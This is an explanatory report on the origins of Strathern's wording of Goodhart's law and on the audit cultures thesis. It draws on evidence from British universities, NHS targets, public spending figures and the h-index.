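# Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law and the audit cultures thesis

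## What did Strathern write, and where did the wording come from?

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article in the journal *European Review* on the assessment of British universities. The law describes what happens to statistics once people use them for control. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated it in 1975 in a paper on monetary policy. Strathern later edited *Audit Cultures* (2000), a collection of essays on what happens to institutions when their work is organised using methods from financial auditing.

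Strathern is a British social anthropologist who did much of her fieldwork among the Mount Hagen people of Papua New Guinea and has also written on kinship and reproductive technology in Britain. She held the William Wyse chair of social anthropology at Cambridge when the article appeared, so she was describing inspections of institutions like her own.

In this report, a measure is a number or grade that people use to tell how much of some quality a person, institution or system has. When nobody can observe the quality directly, the measure is a proxy for it, as an exam mark is for a student's understanding. A target is a value of a measure that someone has to reach because others expect it, reward it or train for it.

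Strathern's example of a measure is a degree class. British universities sort most of their honours graduates into four classes: first, upper second (a 2.1, or "two-one"), lower second (a 2.2) and third. Each class condenses several years of marks into a single grade. An associate editor at Wonkhe, a British higher-education site, went through the published rules of more than 150 universities and found that they calculate the class in different ways, with no standard national system.

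### Goodhart's remark about money

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. Many used the stock of money as an intermediate target, because in past data it had kept a fairly steady relation to nominal income (total income in current prices). If that relation held, a central bank that steered money would also steer income and, through income, inflation. The Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives* acknowledged that even an assurance framed in terms of credit relied in practice on "some workable degree of stability in the relationship between money and income".

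In Britain the relation broke down after a reform that the Bank of England announced in May 1971 under the name Competition and Credit Control. Until 1971 the authorities capped bank lending directly, and the large clearing banks ran a cartel that pegged their lending and deposit rates. The reform ended both, and the authorities were to control credit through interest rates and dealings in government debt instead. Goodhart had made many of the forecasts as an economist at the Bank, and his retrospective *Competition and Credit Control* (2014) explains why they failed.

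Most British companies had both money on deposit and an unused overdraft facility, and could pay a bill from either. Their choice depended on the spread, the gap between the rate a bank charged on loans and the rate it paid on deposits. When the spread was wide, borrowing while holding deposits was expensive, so companies ran their deposits down. When it narrowed, they kept their deposits and borrowed, which increased both bank lending and the money stock. After the cartel ended, banks competed for market share by raising deposit rates and holding down lending rates. The spread shrank, and at times in 1972 and 1973 it turned negative. A company could then profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another, a trade known as the merry-go-round. The Bank made things worse by calling in Special Deposits, which were meant to drain funds from the banks but narrowed the spread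 further.

Economists had missed this because the spread had never moved while they were collecting their data. In schematic form, the relation they needed was

M3 = a + bY + cr + ds

where M3 is a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, Y is income, r is the general level of interest rates and s is the spread. As long as s stays constant, no statistical method can estimate d, and the whole term ds disappears into the constant a. An equation without s therefore fitted the cartel years perfectly well and was useless as a guide to what would happen when the cartel ended. Over the first six banking months of 1973/74, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30 per cent and overshot its forecast by £1,000 million. Goodhart still held in 2014 that much of the increase was artificial and had little significance for the real economy. M1, a narrower measure that he had urged the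 Bank to concentrate on in 1971, stayed close to what the earlier equations predicted.

Nobody here was trying to make M3 look good, which matters for the later history. The banks wanted customers and the companies wanted cheap credit, and neither was accountable for the size of the money stock. M3 remained a correct count of bank deposits and cash throughout, but the Bank could no longer infer spending from it.

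Goodhart stated the general lesson at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings the following year, lists his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first paper to refer to the law. In it he wrote, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He also gave a much more careful version, that past relations depended on the policy of their time and that if the policy changed "there would be no guarantee of their exact continuation in the future". The economist G. R. Steele (1999) quoted this version in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, a short dialogue for students, and suspected that Goodhart had overstated the famous one for effect.

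Goodhart more or less agrees. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person reference entry that a central-banking blog reposted that year, he called it "a humorous, throwaway line" resting on "some limited empirical observation". The observation was that each country had tended to choose the monetary aggregate with the most stable record, and that this aggregate then broke down worst. The choice alone would lead to some disappointment, since the best-looking record is usually partly luck. But without that luck, the chosen aggregate would only be as unreliable as the rest. Goodhart remembered it as more unreliable, which does call for an explanation in terms of control.

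Steele gives a simpler example with the same structure as the monetary case. Sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births might restrict the sale of rings, but couples would then marry without rings or have children without marrying. The correlation is real, but it depends on customs that the policy disturbs, so it would break down even if no one cheated.

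### From a regularity to a measure

By 1986 the financial press had already turned Goodhart's law from a claim about a relation between two quantities into a claim about a single unreliable number. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986), a City column welcoming Goodhart to a company board, credited him with teaching that a statistic is accurate "when used for purposes of observation" but becomes false as soon as someone uses it for control. The columnist joked that the Chancellor had just set a target for sterling M3 so ludicrous that nobody would pay attention to it, so the statistic would doubtless become reliable again. In this version, a target makes a statistic unreliable only if someone acts on the target, a condition that later wordings leave out.

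Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting and examinations, restated Goodhart's law without the economics. In a 1996 chapter called "The 'awful idea of accountability'", he gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and called it "one of the overriding laws of our times". He thought it inescapable because he saw it as the "inevitable corollary" of accountability, the modern practice of making people answer for measured results. His version is about people who know that others will judge them by a number, rather than central banks, regressions and monetary aggregates.

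Strathern took the law from Hoskin, but the compact wording is her own. On page 308 of her article, she gave the now famous sentence, followed it with the example of the 2.1, and then wrote that Hoskin describes this as Goodhart's law, after Goodhart's observation about instruments of monetary control. Her references include Hoskin's chapter but nothing by Goodhart.

McIntyre (2000), a web page that the Cambridge applied mathematician Michael McIntyre last updated in October 2001, credited Strathern, "following Hoskin", with restating the law "more succinctly and more generally". McIntyre also called the law a sociological analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since measuring a system usually disturbs it. The comparison is memorable but somewhat misleading, because measuring M3 would not by itself have sent companies onto the merry-go-round. They went onto it because the Bank of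 England changed how it tried to control credit.

Goodhart's reference entry likewise credits Hoskin with showing the law's wider use and Strathern with having "restated the same concept". Many people now quote her sentence as if it were the law's original text.

Goodhart may not have been first. The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a parallel law: the more a quantitative social indicator is used in decisions, the more subject it becomes to "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts the processes it is meant to monitor. Jeffery Rodamar argued in *There ought to be a law!* (2018) that Campbell has the better claim to priority because versions of his law date to 1969.

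### What the 2.1 example means

Strathern's second sentence, about students, says that the more a 2.1 "becomes an expectation", "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances." "Discriminator" has its technical sense here, a measure that can tell better performances from worse ones.

Suppose, for example, that a university gives firsts to 10 per cent of its students, 2.1s to 40 per cent, 2.2s to 40 per cent and thirds to 10 per cent. The chance that two graduates picked at random hold different classes is one minus the sum of the squared shares, or 66 per cent. Now suppose that everyone comes to expect a 2.1, and the shares move to 10 per cent firsts, 80 per cent 2.1s and 10 per cent 2.2s. The chance falls to 34 per cent, so an employer can use degree class to separate two applicants only about a third of the time, down from about two thirds.

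Most people who repeat Strathern's sentence have gaming in mind, which means raising a measured value without improving the thing it should measure, or while harming it. Her own example does not require gaming, because every one of those 2.1s might be deserved. If students work harder because they expect a 2.1, and more of them reach the standard, the target has worked, and the grade sorts them less well as a result. Similarly, a swimming badge that every child in a school has earned is no help in picking the swimming team, even though it correctly shows that every child can swim.

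A degree class can keep its standard while becoming less useful for telling students apart. British universities use external examiners, academics from other institutions who check how a department assesses its students. According to HEPI's *Comparability of degree standards* (2014), their duties include reporting on whether standards are appropriate and, in some cases, whether they are comparable with those elsewhere. Examiners could answer yes to both questions every year while more and more students received 2.1s.

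A commentary in Times Higher Education described such a pile-up from a teacher's perspective. The commentator wrote that students expect a 2.1, and that at many universities most firsts are now excellent 2.1s and most 2.2s are poor 2.1s. The proposed cause is less innocent than in the swimming case. Students fear a 2.2 more than they want a first, so obliging lecturers hand out meticulous notes and then set exams that students can answer by repeating them. This is within the rules, but the higher marks need not reflect better understanding. Strathern's sentence about the 2.1 covers both cases without distinguishing between them.

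### The formulations side by side

| Formulation | What fails | Under what pressure | How certain the failure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart, 1975 | A regularity in past data, such as the relation between money and income | Use of the regularity for control | A tendency ("will tend to collapse") |
| Hoskin, 1996 | The measure, which turns bad | Becoming a target, in a setting where people answer for results | Every case |
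| Strathern, 1997, first sentence | The measure, which stops being good | Becoming a target | Every case |
| Strathern, 1997, on the 2.1 | The grade's power to separate students | Growing expectation | A matter of degree |

Goodhart was generous to say that Strathern restated "the same concept". His claim is about a relation between two quantities, which can break down even if every number stays accurate, whereas hers is about one measure and the people it ranks. The claims overlap when the measure is a proxy, because a proxy is only as good as its relation to the quality it stands for, and Goodhart expected such relations to break down when used for control.

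Strathern's wording is milder than Hoskin's in one respect, because a measure that "ceases to be a good measure" may still be a middling one, whereas Hoskin's has become bad. Both leave out Goodhart's "tend". Strathern's next sentence, about the 2.1, partly restores that qualification, since "the more" and "the poorer" describe a gradual effect in which a mild expectation does mild damage. The two sentences do not quite fit together, because a measure can't both stop being good the moment it becomes a target and get gradually poorer as the expectation grows. The sentence about the 2.1 is more defensible and a better guide to what she had observed, and the first is best read as a short summary of it.

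On its own, the headline is thirteen words long and needs no statistics, and a nurse or a head teacher can apply it on first hearing, which they could not do with a remark about the demand for money. But the short version leaves out what the measure was good for. M3 still counted deposits accurately after it had stopped being a guide to spending, and a 2.1 can certify a standard long after it has stopped picking out the better students. Some quotations leave out more. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, a blog post that reproduces several of Strathern's sentences, omits the "2.1" from the second one, so the sentence describes examination performance in general as a poor discriminator and loses the point about one crowded grade.

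The popular version also omits a remark Strathern made directly after naming Goodhart's law. She wrote that targets that seem measurable "become enticing tools for improvement". She expected institutions to want such targets even though she had just explained why they spoil measures.

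## How does auditing change the institution it checks?

Strathern's article is mostly about audit, and her example of the 2.1 takes up only a few lines. An audit is ordinarily an outside accountant's check of a company's books, but here it means any formal procedure, modelled on that check, for checking an institution's performance. An auditee is a person or institution that knowingly undergoes such a check. An audit culture is a setting in which the methods and language of financial accounting are used to organise non-financial work, such as teaching or nursing.

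In *‘Improving ratings’*, Strathern wrote that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Several people each explained a different part of how that could happen.

### The steps of the argument

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described an "audit explosion" in Britain in his 1994 pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* and expanded on the idea in *The Audit Society* (1997). The anthropologists Cris Shore and Susan Wright repeat his list of examples in *Audit Culture Revisited* (2015). Besides financial audits, Britain now had audits of teaching, medicine, waste management, stress and auditing systems themselves. Power traced the growth to the public-sector reforms of the 1980s. Governments gave public bodies more independence but still wanted central control, and audit maintained at least the appearance of that control.

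An auditor cannot watch every lecture or operation, so many audits examine the institution's system for monitoring itself. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* reproduces passages in which Strathern describes this happening in British universities. Teaching Quality Assessment, a national inspection of university departments, looked at how a department organised its teaching and examining rather than what its students knew. The Research Assessment Exercise graded research, but it also gave credit for a good "research culture". Strathern compared this credit to giving exam candidates marks for bringing their pencils.

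An institution that expects its procedures to be examined has good reason to adopt ones that inspectors can follow. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, located the "generative engine" of the audit society in organisations that build control systems and reporting structures so that outsiders can inspect them.

Shore and Wright extended the argument from the institution to its staff. They called the result "coercive accountability", the title of their chapter in *Audit Cultures*, and drew on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's work on how people come to discipline themselves. Inspectors visit rarely, so the system depends on lecturers applying the inspectors' standards between visits. In a reply to the critic Maguire, printed with his comment as *Audit culture and anthropology*, they wrote that academic audit works properly only if it induces "a large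 measure of self-policing".

Staff find auditing hard to oppose because they believe in accountability themselves. Strathern called audit the place where "the financial and the moral meet", and a lecturer who objects to an inspection of teaching can easily look opposed to good teaching. A review of *Audit Cultures* by the Italian Fondazione Bassetti quotes the remark that such practices are "almost impossible to criticize in principle". The inspectors are often colleagues, too, and the essay *I wanted to be an academic, not a 'creative'* quotes Strathern's description of the auditors as "ourselves".

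Claims about how many audits take place, or how a university has rearranged its departments, are much easier to check than the claim that lecturers now judge their own worth in an auditor's terms. Lecturers can complete an audit form correctly without judging themselves that way.

### Why Strathern called assessment "runaway"

A financial audit can end once the accountant reports that the accounts are a fair record, because nobody asks for them to be fairer next year. A rating, however, can usually be improved. A department that gets a 4 on a scale of 5 learns how it performed and that its managers will want a higher rating next. In Strathern's account, a description of performance becomes a demand to improve it, and every other department faces the same demand. She wrote of the "runaway character" of this process because it has no natural stopping point.

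Following Hoskin, Strathern traced the habit to university examinations. Cambridge developed written and oral examinations from the mid-eighteenth century, and a 1792 proposal would have had examiners give every answer a numerical mark so that the best candidate could be "Number One". Once writing had made results permanent and numbers had made them comparable, people could set a level of performance in advance and tell others to reach it, which Strathern called "a new morality of attainment". The phrase in Hoskin's title, "the awful idea of accountability", dates from around 1800.

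Shore and Wright then turn to the United States, using research by Hoskin and Macve. In 1817 Sylvanus Thayer, the new head of the military academy at West Point, introduced a grading system borrowed from the École Polytechnique in France. Instructors tested cadets daily, weekly and half-yearly on a seven-point scale and also graded their conduct. The final mark determined how prestigious a cadet's first posting would be. Graduates then took the method into armouries, railways and industrial companies, where written rules went down the hierarchy and numerical reports came back up.

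If this history is right, universities had helped to invent the kind of audit that accountants brought into them in the 1980s. It also makes the academics' complaint more awkward, since they had been grading students in this way for almost two centuries. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, a sharp critique of Power, points to audits older than those of companies, carried out by the medieval English Exchequer and described in a treatise of the late 1170s. That weakens the idea that every modern audit descends from the checking of company accounts.

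### What the anthropologists found

*Audit Cultures* (Strathern, 2000) contains an introduction and ten chapters, several of them about universities. Its method is ethnographic, which means that a researcher observes people at work over a long period and describes what they do, including what they no longer notice. Anthropologists who study audit this way treat an inspection as a custom with its own rituals, much as they would treat a wedding.

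Richard Harper studied the International Monetary Fund, whose officers go on missions to member countries to assess their economies. According to the Fondazione Bassetti review, he found that the officers gather macroeconomic data on the spot but have to work out what the data mean with local officials at different levels and among themselves. They do this through negotiation and rather ceremonial meetings that produce a policy framework everyone can accept. Even an audit of a country's finances therefore depends on personal relations. Harper's finding concerns how auditors arrive at their assessment, however, and provides little evidence about whether the country changes as a result.

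Maryon McDonald's chapter on the European Commission complicates the thesis. The Commission's staff come from countries with different languages and traditions of public service, and they have different ideas of what good government involves. They will therefore also disagree about what accountability means, so one set of procedures need not produce one culture.

Eleanor Rimoldi came closest to showing that audit changes the work itself. She compared university teaching and vocational training in New Zealand, in subjects from critical theory to beauty therapy. Quality-control protocols had divided the once continuous process of learning a skill into "units of learning" and separate competences. Assessors can check off a unit more easily than they can judge gradual improvement, and Rimoldi found that the training had begun to follow the checklist.

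### The Research Assessment Exercise

The Research Assessment Exercise, which ran at intervals from 1986 to 2008, is a good test of the whole argument. Panels of academics graded the research of each university department, for most of that period on a seven-point scale from 1 to 5* ("five star"). Wright (2008) reviewed the evidence on the exercise in *Measurements and Distortions*. She helped to build the audit cultures thesis and so is not neutral, but much of her material comes from a parliamentary committee and other official reports.

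The public bodies that fund universities used the research grades to distribute 14 per cent of their research budget after the first exercise, 30 per cent after the second in 1989, and all of it from 1992. Teaching money still depended on student numbers, whatever the teaching inspectors reported, so the research grade was the only result that could secure or ruin a department's finances.

Universities reorganised around the research assessment. Most put a senior manager in charge of the next submission, and consultants ran rehearsals. Liverpool appointed 40 "star" professors and spent £1 million on teaching support so that existing staff could concentrate on research. Some universities founded on interdisciplinary units restructured to match the assessment panels, because work that fell between two panels might be rated poorly by both.

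Departments also had to decide whom to submit, because their income depended on both their grade and the number of people they entered. Suppose a grade 4 earns one unit of money per person and a grade 5 earns 1.6. A department of 20 that enters everyone and gets a 4 receives 20 units. If it leaves out six people and gets a 5, it receives 14 × 1.6 = 22.4 units without doing any better research. The six become "not research active" and take on more teaching, and Wright thought it might be almost impossible to recover from the label. In one set of figures she cites, departments had entered 64 per cent of their male academics and 46 per cent of the women.

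The rules changed as academics adapted to them. In 1986 panels considered everything a researcher had published, which rewarded quantity. In 1992 they asked for the two best pieces along with publication totals, and from 1996 for the four best pieces. Academics then needed four publications in time for each round, and some split one substantial study into several thin articles, known as salami-slicing. The exercise also took up the time of the people who ran it. Power wrote in Times Higher Education that his colleague Paul Preston would spend the summer of 1996 reading submissions instead of doing his own research.

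The case fits Shore and Wright's claim about self-policing less well. In a 2006 union survey of 1,500 academics that Wright cites, 87 per cent thought the exercise had negative effects on research, and only 17 per cent agreed that it promoted healthy competition and rewarded excellence. People with such opinions may comply fully, but they have hardly adopted the auditor's view of their work. Strathern's point about provision also fits only partly, because the panels did read the research. It better describes the teaching inspections.

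Her "runaway" is easy to see in the 2001 results. In 1996, 31 per cent of the researchers entered had worked in departments graded 5 or 5*, and five years later the figure was 55 per cent. Paying all departments at the old rates would have cost another £206 million, but the government provided £30 million. The funding bodies protected the two top grades, cut the rate for grade 4 and stopped research funding for everything below it. A grade 4 had been a good result in 1996, but Wright says it could now be "a death sentence for a department". The 2.1 also became crowded, but graduates who already have one don't lose money as a result.

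It is unclear how much British research had really improved. A group of 290 overseas experts checked the top grades and rejected only nine, but two senior academics told the parliamentary committee that the rise was due to "game playing". Wright also reports Charlton's argument that the exercise discouraged ambitious science, which rests partly on Britain having 9 Nobel laureates from 1987 to 2006 against 126 for the United States. That is weak evidence, because the prizes often reward work done decades earlier, so much of the winning work must predate the exercise. England's funding body conceded that any assessment this important "will distort the very thing it intends to measure".

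### A wider definition

In *Audit Culture*, Shore and Wright (2024) apply the thesis far beyond universities. They use the term "audit culture" for contexts in which "the principles, techniques and rationale of financial accounting" have become dominant in how society is organised. Their examples include hospital care, military interventions, the credit ratings of countries, employee-of-the-month schemes and the smiley faces that customers award to a service desk. They also argue that audits influence people through pleasure as well as coercion, because people who score well often enjoy it.

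The wider definition captures real similarities, but it is harder to test. A credit rating and a smiley face involve no inspection of procedures, and nobody has to prepare a file for either. Shore and Wright say the cases share a family resemblance because each has some economic logic and some technique for putting unlike things on a common scale. Almost everything in a modern organisation fits that description. Maltby had already made a similar complaint about Power, who wrote that what audit practices "really" are matters less than how people use the idea of audit. On those terms, almost anything with the word "audit" in its name can count as further evidence for the thesis.

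### Criticisms and Power's reply

In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discussed three criticisms of his own work: it was too centred on Britain, it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", and it had no theory of how audit persists.

The charge about Britain is serious for Power. As Maltby reports, Hood and colleagues studied public management in eight countries in 2004 and found that the role of audit had not increased dramatically and had, if anything, declined. *Audit Cultures* is less open to the charge, since it has chapters on Washington, Brussels and New Zealand. Still, the effects probably vary a lot from place to place. Maguire, writing from Dublin, described an Irish system of "quality improvement" that was milder than the British one, and he thought Shore and Wright had given too much weight to higher education.

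Sampling on the dependent variable means choosing cases because they already show the outcome one wants to explain. A researcher who visits only hospitals where audit has done harm will find harm every time, and will learn nothing about how often audit causes it. Maltby quotes Power as recommending that researchers concentrate on "the evidence of negative consequences", which would build in this bias. The criticism applies just as strongly to *Audit Cultures*. Several contributors wrote about their own profession at a time when many academics felt under siege, and the book has no matched group of unaudited institutions. An ethnography can show in convincing detail how a checklist altered a course in beauty therapy, but not how many courses changed in the same way.

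The book explains the mechanism better, using Shore and Wright's idea of self-policing, but it is vague about how self-policing takes hold in an ordinary working week. Power replied with a model of the audit trail, which he posted in 2019 and published in print in 2021. An audit trail is the chain of records that lets a checker work back from a final report to the events behind it. For example, when a government asks universities to report on the social impact of their research, somebody has to decide what counts as a trace of impact, and staff have to record it and pass it on. Power argues that people who do this repeatedly become disposed to keep doing it. They come to treat the records as the facts of performance, even when they know how much the records leave out, and they extend the practice to activities that no regulator has asked about. Each round of reporting therefore prepares them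 for the next, which would explain how academics can despise an exercise and still spend years getting ready for it.

The model also softens Power's verdict on audit. Records can make visible a value that an organisation would otherwise neglect. Power cites the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood's example of the cost of patient care, which was only an idea among health economists until accounting turned it into something a hospital could act on. He now describes accounting for values as a trade-off between risks and benefits.

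Power presents the model as an answer to his critics, but it fully answers only the complaint about mechanism. It cannot show how common the harm is, in Britain or elsewhere. It does help researchers choose fairer cases, because Power discusses the conditions under which audit trails should have strong or weak effects. Researchers could study places where the model predicts little change and check whether any occurred.

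### The case for audit

Universities spend public money, but before the 1980s the state did little to check how they used it. A writer in the London Review of Books recalled that universities had "gone easy on the drones", tolerating idle colleagues to preserve everyone else's autonomy. The writer thought that inspection and the publication of its results had "a bracing effect". The share of young people entering higher education rose from 5 per cent in the 1960s to nearly half by 2007, while government funding per student fell by 40 per cent in the twenty years to 1997. The state therefore also needed to check whether teaching had suffered.

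The alternative to audit was often the private judgment of senior professionals, which is also flawed. Wright admits that peer review leaves room for "bullying and cronyism", although she thinks academics restrain themselves because they know they will be reviewed in turn. The Research Assessment Exercise also helped some outsiders, the former polytechnics that became universities in 1992. They had never received basic research funding, and even low grades that year brought them some.

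Maltby thinks Power left out the people who want more effective audits, such as employees who would have changed jobs if an auditor had warned them that their company was failing. Campaigners regularly demand environmental and social audits, which companies regularly resist. In 1997 an audit by the accountants Ernst & Young exposed lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam. Maltby concludes that the audit society literature amounts to "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". That is unfair to Rimoldi, whose evidence concerns the training rather than the trainers' pride, but it is a reasonable warning about a literature to which so many audited people contribute.

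Shore and Wright's best reply to Maguire is about cost. They cite a 2001 estimate that audit and assessment cost English higher education £250 million a year, equal to the pay of 10,000 lecturers, and that only 0.1 per cent of teaching inspections ended in failure. The failure rate is ambiguous, because it would be just as low if fear of inspection had made every department competent. Their other complaint is stronger: departments that did badly, often because they were short of money, lost funding when they needed help to improve. That was a decision about how to use the results, and a government could reverse it without abolishing the inspections. Wright noticed a similar division in attitudes to the Research Assessment Exercise, where academics broadly trusted the panels that awarded the grades but not the funding bodies that used them to allocate money.

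## Does a measure always fail once it becomes a target?

Suppose a government expects hospitals to deal with every emergency patient within four hours. Staff might treat people faster, which would be a real improvement, or enter false times, which would be gaming. If every hospital reached the target, the figure could no longer be used to tell them apart. All three effects can occur together. Strathern's sentence covers the gaming and the lost ability to compare hospitals, but it does not mention that performance might improve.

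### Does the 2.1 still separate graduates?

Strathern's own example is easy to check because universities report how many graduates get each class of degree. Shortly before her article appeared, the 2.1 overtook the 2.2 as the most common class. Times Higher Education reported that in 1994/95 British universities gave 7 per cent of graduates a first and 41 per cent a 2.1, so 48 per cent had a 2.1 or better.

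*Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026), from the Office for Students, the regulator of English higher education, has the best recent figures. The share of graduates with a 2.1 or better rose from 67.5 per cent in 2010-11 to 84.5 per cent in 2020-21, then fell to 77.2 per cent in 2023-24. Any comparison with 1994/95 is approximate, because the older figure covers first degrees from the whole United Kingdom. The regulator counts only UK-resident students who started full-time at one of 142 English institutions and left with a classified honours degree.

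An employer who asks only whether an applicant has a 2.1 or better gets a yes or a no. Information theory has a measure, called entropy, of how much such an answer can tell the employer on average. If a share p of graduates can answer yes, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When half of them can answer yes, H is 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry. When all of them can, H is zero, because the employer already knows the answer. For 2020-21, p is 0.845 and the two terms are 0.205 and 0.417, so H is about 0.62 bits. The same method works for the question "first or not?" and for the whole scale, with one term for each class.

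| Year | 2.1 or better | Entropy of "2.1 or better?" | Entropy of "first or not?" | Entropy of the whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994/95 (UK) | 48% | 1.00 | 0.37 | not known |
| 2010-11 (England) | 67.5% | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.62 |
| 2020-21 (England) | 84.5% | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.54 |
| 2023-24 (England) | 77.2% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.64 |

Entropy limits how much an employer can learn from a label, but it does not measure whether the label is accurate. If a university awarded 2.1s by tossing a coin, its results would have a full bit of entropy but would provide no evidence of ability.

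The figures for "2.1 or better" support Strathern, since by 2020-21 the label had lost more than a third of its capacity to distinguish between graduates. But she made her claim when the label was close to its most informative. Entropy peaks when half of graduates get a 2.1 or better, and almost exactly half did in 1994/95. Until then, the growing number of 2.1s had made the label more informative. Her claim that a 2.1 discriminates less well as it becomes more expected therefore holds only once more than half of students get one. The label has also recovered a little since 2021, although students still expect a 2.1.

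The full scale of degree classes separates graduates about as well as it did in 2010-11. Firsts were then too rare to separate many people, but by 2020-21 they split graduates fairly evenly and had replaced the 2.1 as the useful dividing line. The chance that two graduates picked at random held different classes was 63 per cent in 2010-11, 62 per cent in 2020-21 and 64 per cent in 2023-24, whereas in the invented example earlier it fell from 66 to 34 per cent. An employer who wanted to be as selective as before could ask for a first, but could not raise the requirement again, because there is no class above a first.

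It is harder to tell whether the extra high grades are accurate. The Office for Students used the 2010-11 relation between students' degree class and their university, subject, entry qualifications and age to predict what later students would have received if that relation had not changed. For 2023-24 it predicted that 67.4 per cent would get a 2.1 or better and 17.7 per cent a first. The actual shares were 77.2 and 28.8 per cent, which leaves 9.8 and 11.1 percentage points unexplained. The unexplained 11.1 points amount to nearly 40 per cent of all firsts.

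The "unexplained" remainder may include earned gains, because the model has no variable for better teaching or harder work. It also includes the effects of the pandemic, and may include real inflation. The regulator's press statement, the Office for Students' *Proportion of first class degrees falls for third consecutive year*, mentions changes to the algorithms that turn a student's marks into a class. Such changes can let a university award more firsts even if marks stay the same.

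In *Grade Inflation in UK Higher Education*, the economist Ray Bachan used figures for 100 universities and found about 10 per cent more good degrees in 2012 than in 2006, after allowing for differences in students and resources. Bachan called this grade inflation, but the figures would look the same if students had become more diligent.

A change in who gets first-class degrees gives some reason for suspicion. In 2010-11, students who entered with at least three As at A-level were about five times as likely to get a first as those who entered with three Ds. By 2023-24 they were less than twice as likely: 45.0 per cent of them got a first, against 23.9 per cent of those with three Ds. Either universities had become far better at teaching their weakest entrants, or a first had become easier to get.

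The rise also varied by subject, according to HEPI's *Ten-year analysis finds striking differences in grade inflation across subject areas* (2026). Top grades increased less in economics and physics than in performing arts or computing. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation ‘weaker’ in subjects with more in-person exams* (2026) linked the smaller increases to in-person exams. How a subject is examined may well matter, but physics and performing arts differ in many other ways.

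### Gaming in English hospitals and ambulances

From 2001, England's Department of Health condensed about 50 targets into a published star rating for each National Health Service (NHS) organisation. Managers of poorly rated organisations could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

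Reported performance improved substantially. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an accident and emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Once 75 per cent became a key target, even the worst service got close to 70 per cent.

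Some of the improvement was false. If ambulance crews record their times honestly, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly with each minute. In some services it jumped at eight minutes and fell sharply just after. Inspectors found evidence in a third of services that staff had "corrected" late times. Services also had discretion over which calls to class as life-threatening, and the share of calls classed that way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50.

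Some hospitals also drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the department could be sure of seeing them within four hours. To meet a separate target for admitting people to a bed, one hospital put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

In the worst case, an eye department met its target for new patients without falsifying any figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

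Bevan and Hood found gaming in between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations, depending on the investigation. The lower figure comes from spot checks that found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 hospital trusts, and the higher one from the ambulance services. Neither is a reliable estimate for the whole NHS, because nobody audited the figures systematically, a gap Bevan and Hood called an "audit hole". This is awkward for the audit cultures thesis, because the health service had many inspectors, but few of them checked whether the numbers were true.

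Patient surveys provide an independent check on the official figures for the four-hour target. In 2002/03 most hospitals officially saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients said they were seen in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the patients' figure was 77 per cent. If the patients remembered correctly, the official figures were about 20 points too high. But both rose by similar amounts, so the official figures were still a fair guide to the direction of change.

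### Public spending and the h-index

Officials can also change a figure by reclassifying what goes into it. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, studied this in British government accounts, using official documents and more than 100 interviews with people who ran or observed the system. They distinguish the true value of spending in a category from the reported value. The two should match if nobody has a reason to misreport, but the reported value will tend to exceed the true one if ministers get credit for high spending, and fall short if they get blamed for it.

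Three cases come from the British government. In 2011 the government, which had promised to protect the aid budget from cuts, used it to fund the BBC World Service, which the unprotected Foreign Office had previously funded. Under the Private Finance Initiative, contractors borrowed the money to build schools and hospitals and the government repaid them over decades, so the debt did not appear as public debt. As late as 2016-17, up to £33 billion of these liabilities were still excluded from the official measure of public debt. In 2003 the Ministry of Defence used new accounting rules to plan a transfer of £1 billion a year from non-cash costs, such as depreciation, into cash it could spend. The Treasury attributed 35 per cent of the sum to accounting changes contrived to show savings.

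None of this was clearly illegal, but the sums were large enough to decide whether a government kept its own borrowing rules. The main damage was to comparisons over time, because a category no longer contained the same things each year. The idea of a true value is also unclear, since whether the World Service counts as aid depends on what one means by aid, and an auditor cannot settle that by checking receipts. Hood and Piotrowska chose their cases to prove that such gaming exists, so the cases, like the studies of audit, cannot show how common it is.

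A measure can also fail without any proven gaming. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each, and universities use the number in hiring and promotion. Koltun and Hafner's *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021) compared rankings by h-index and by scientific awards for 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. In physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019.

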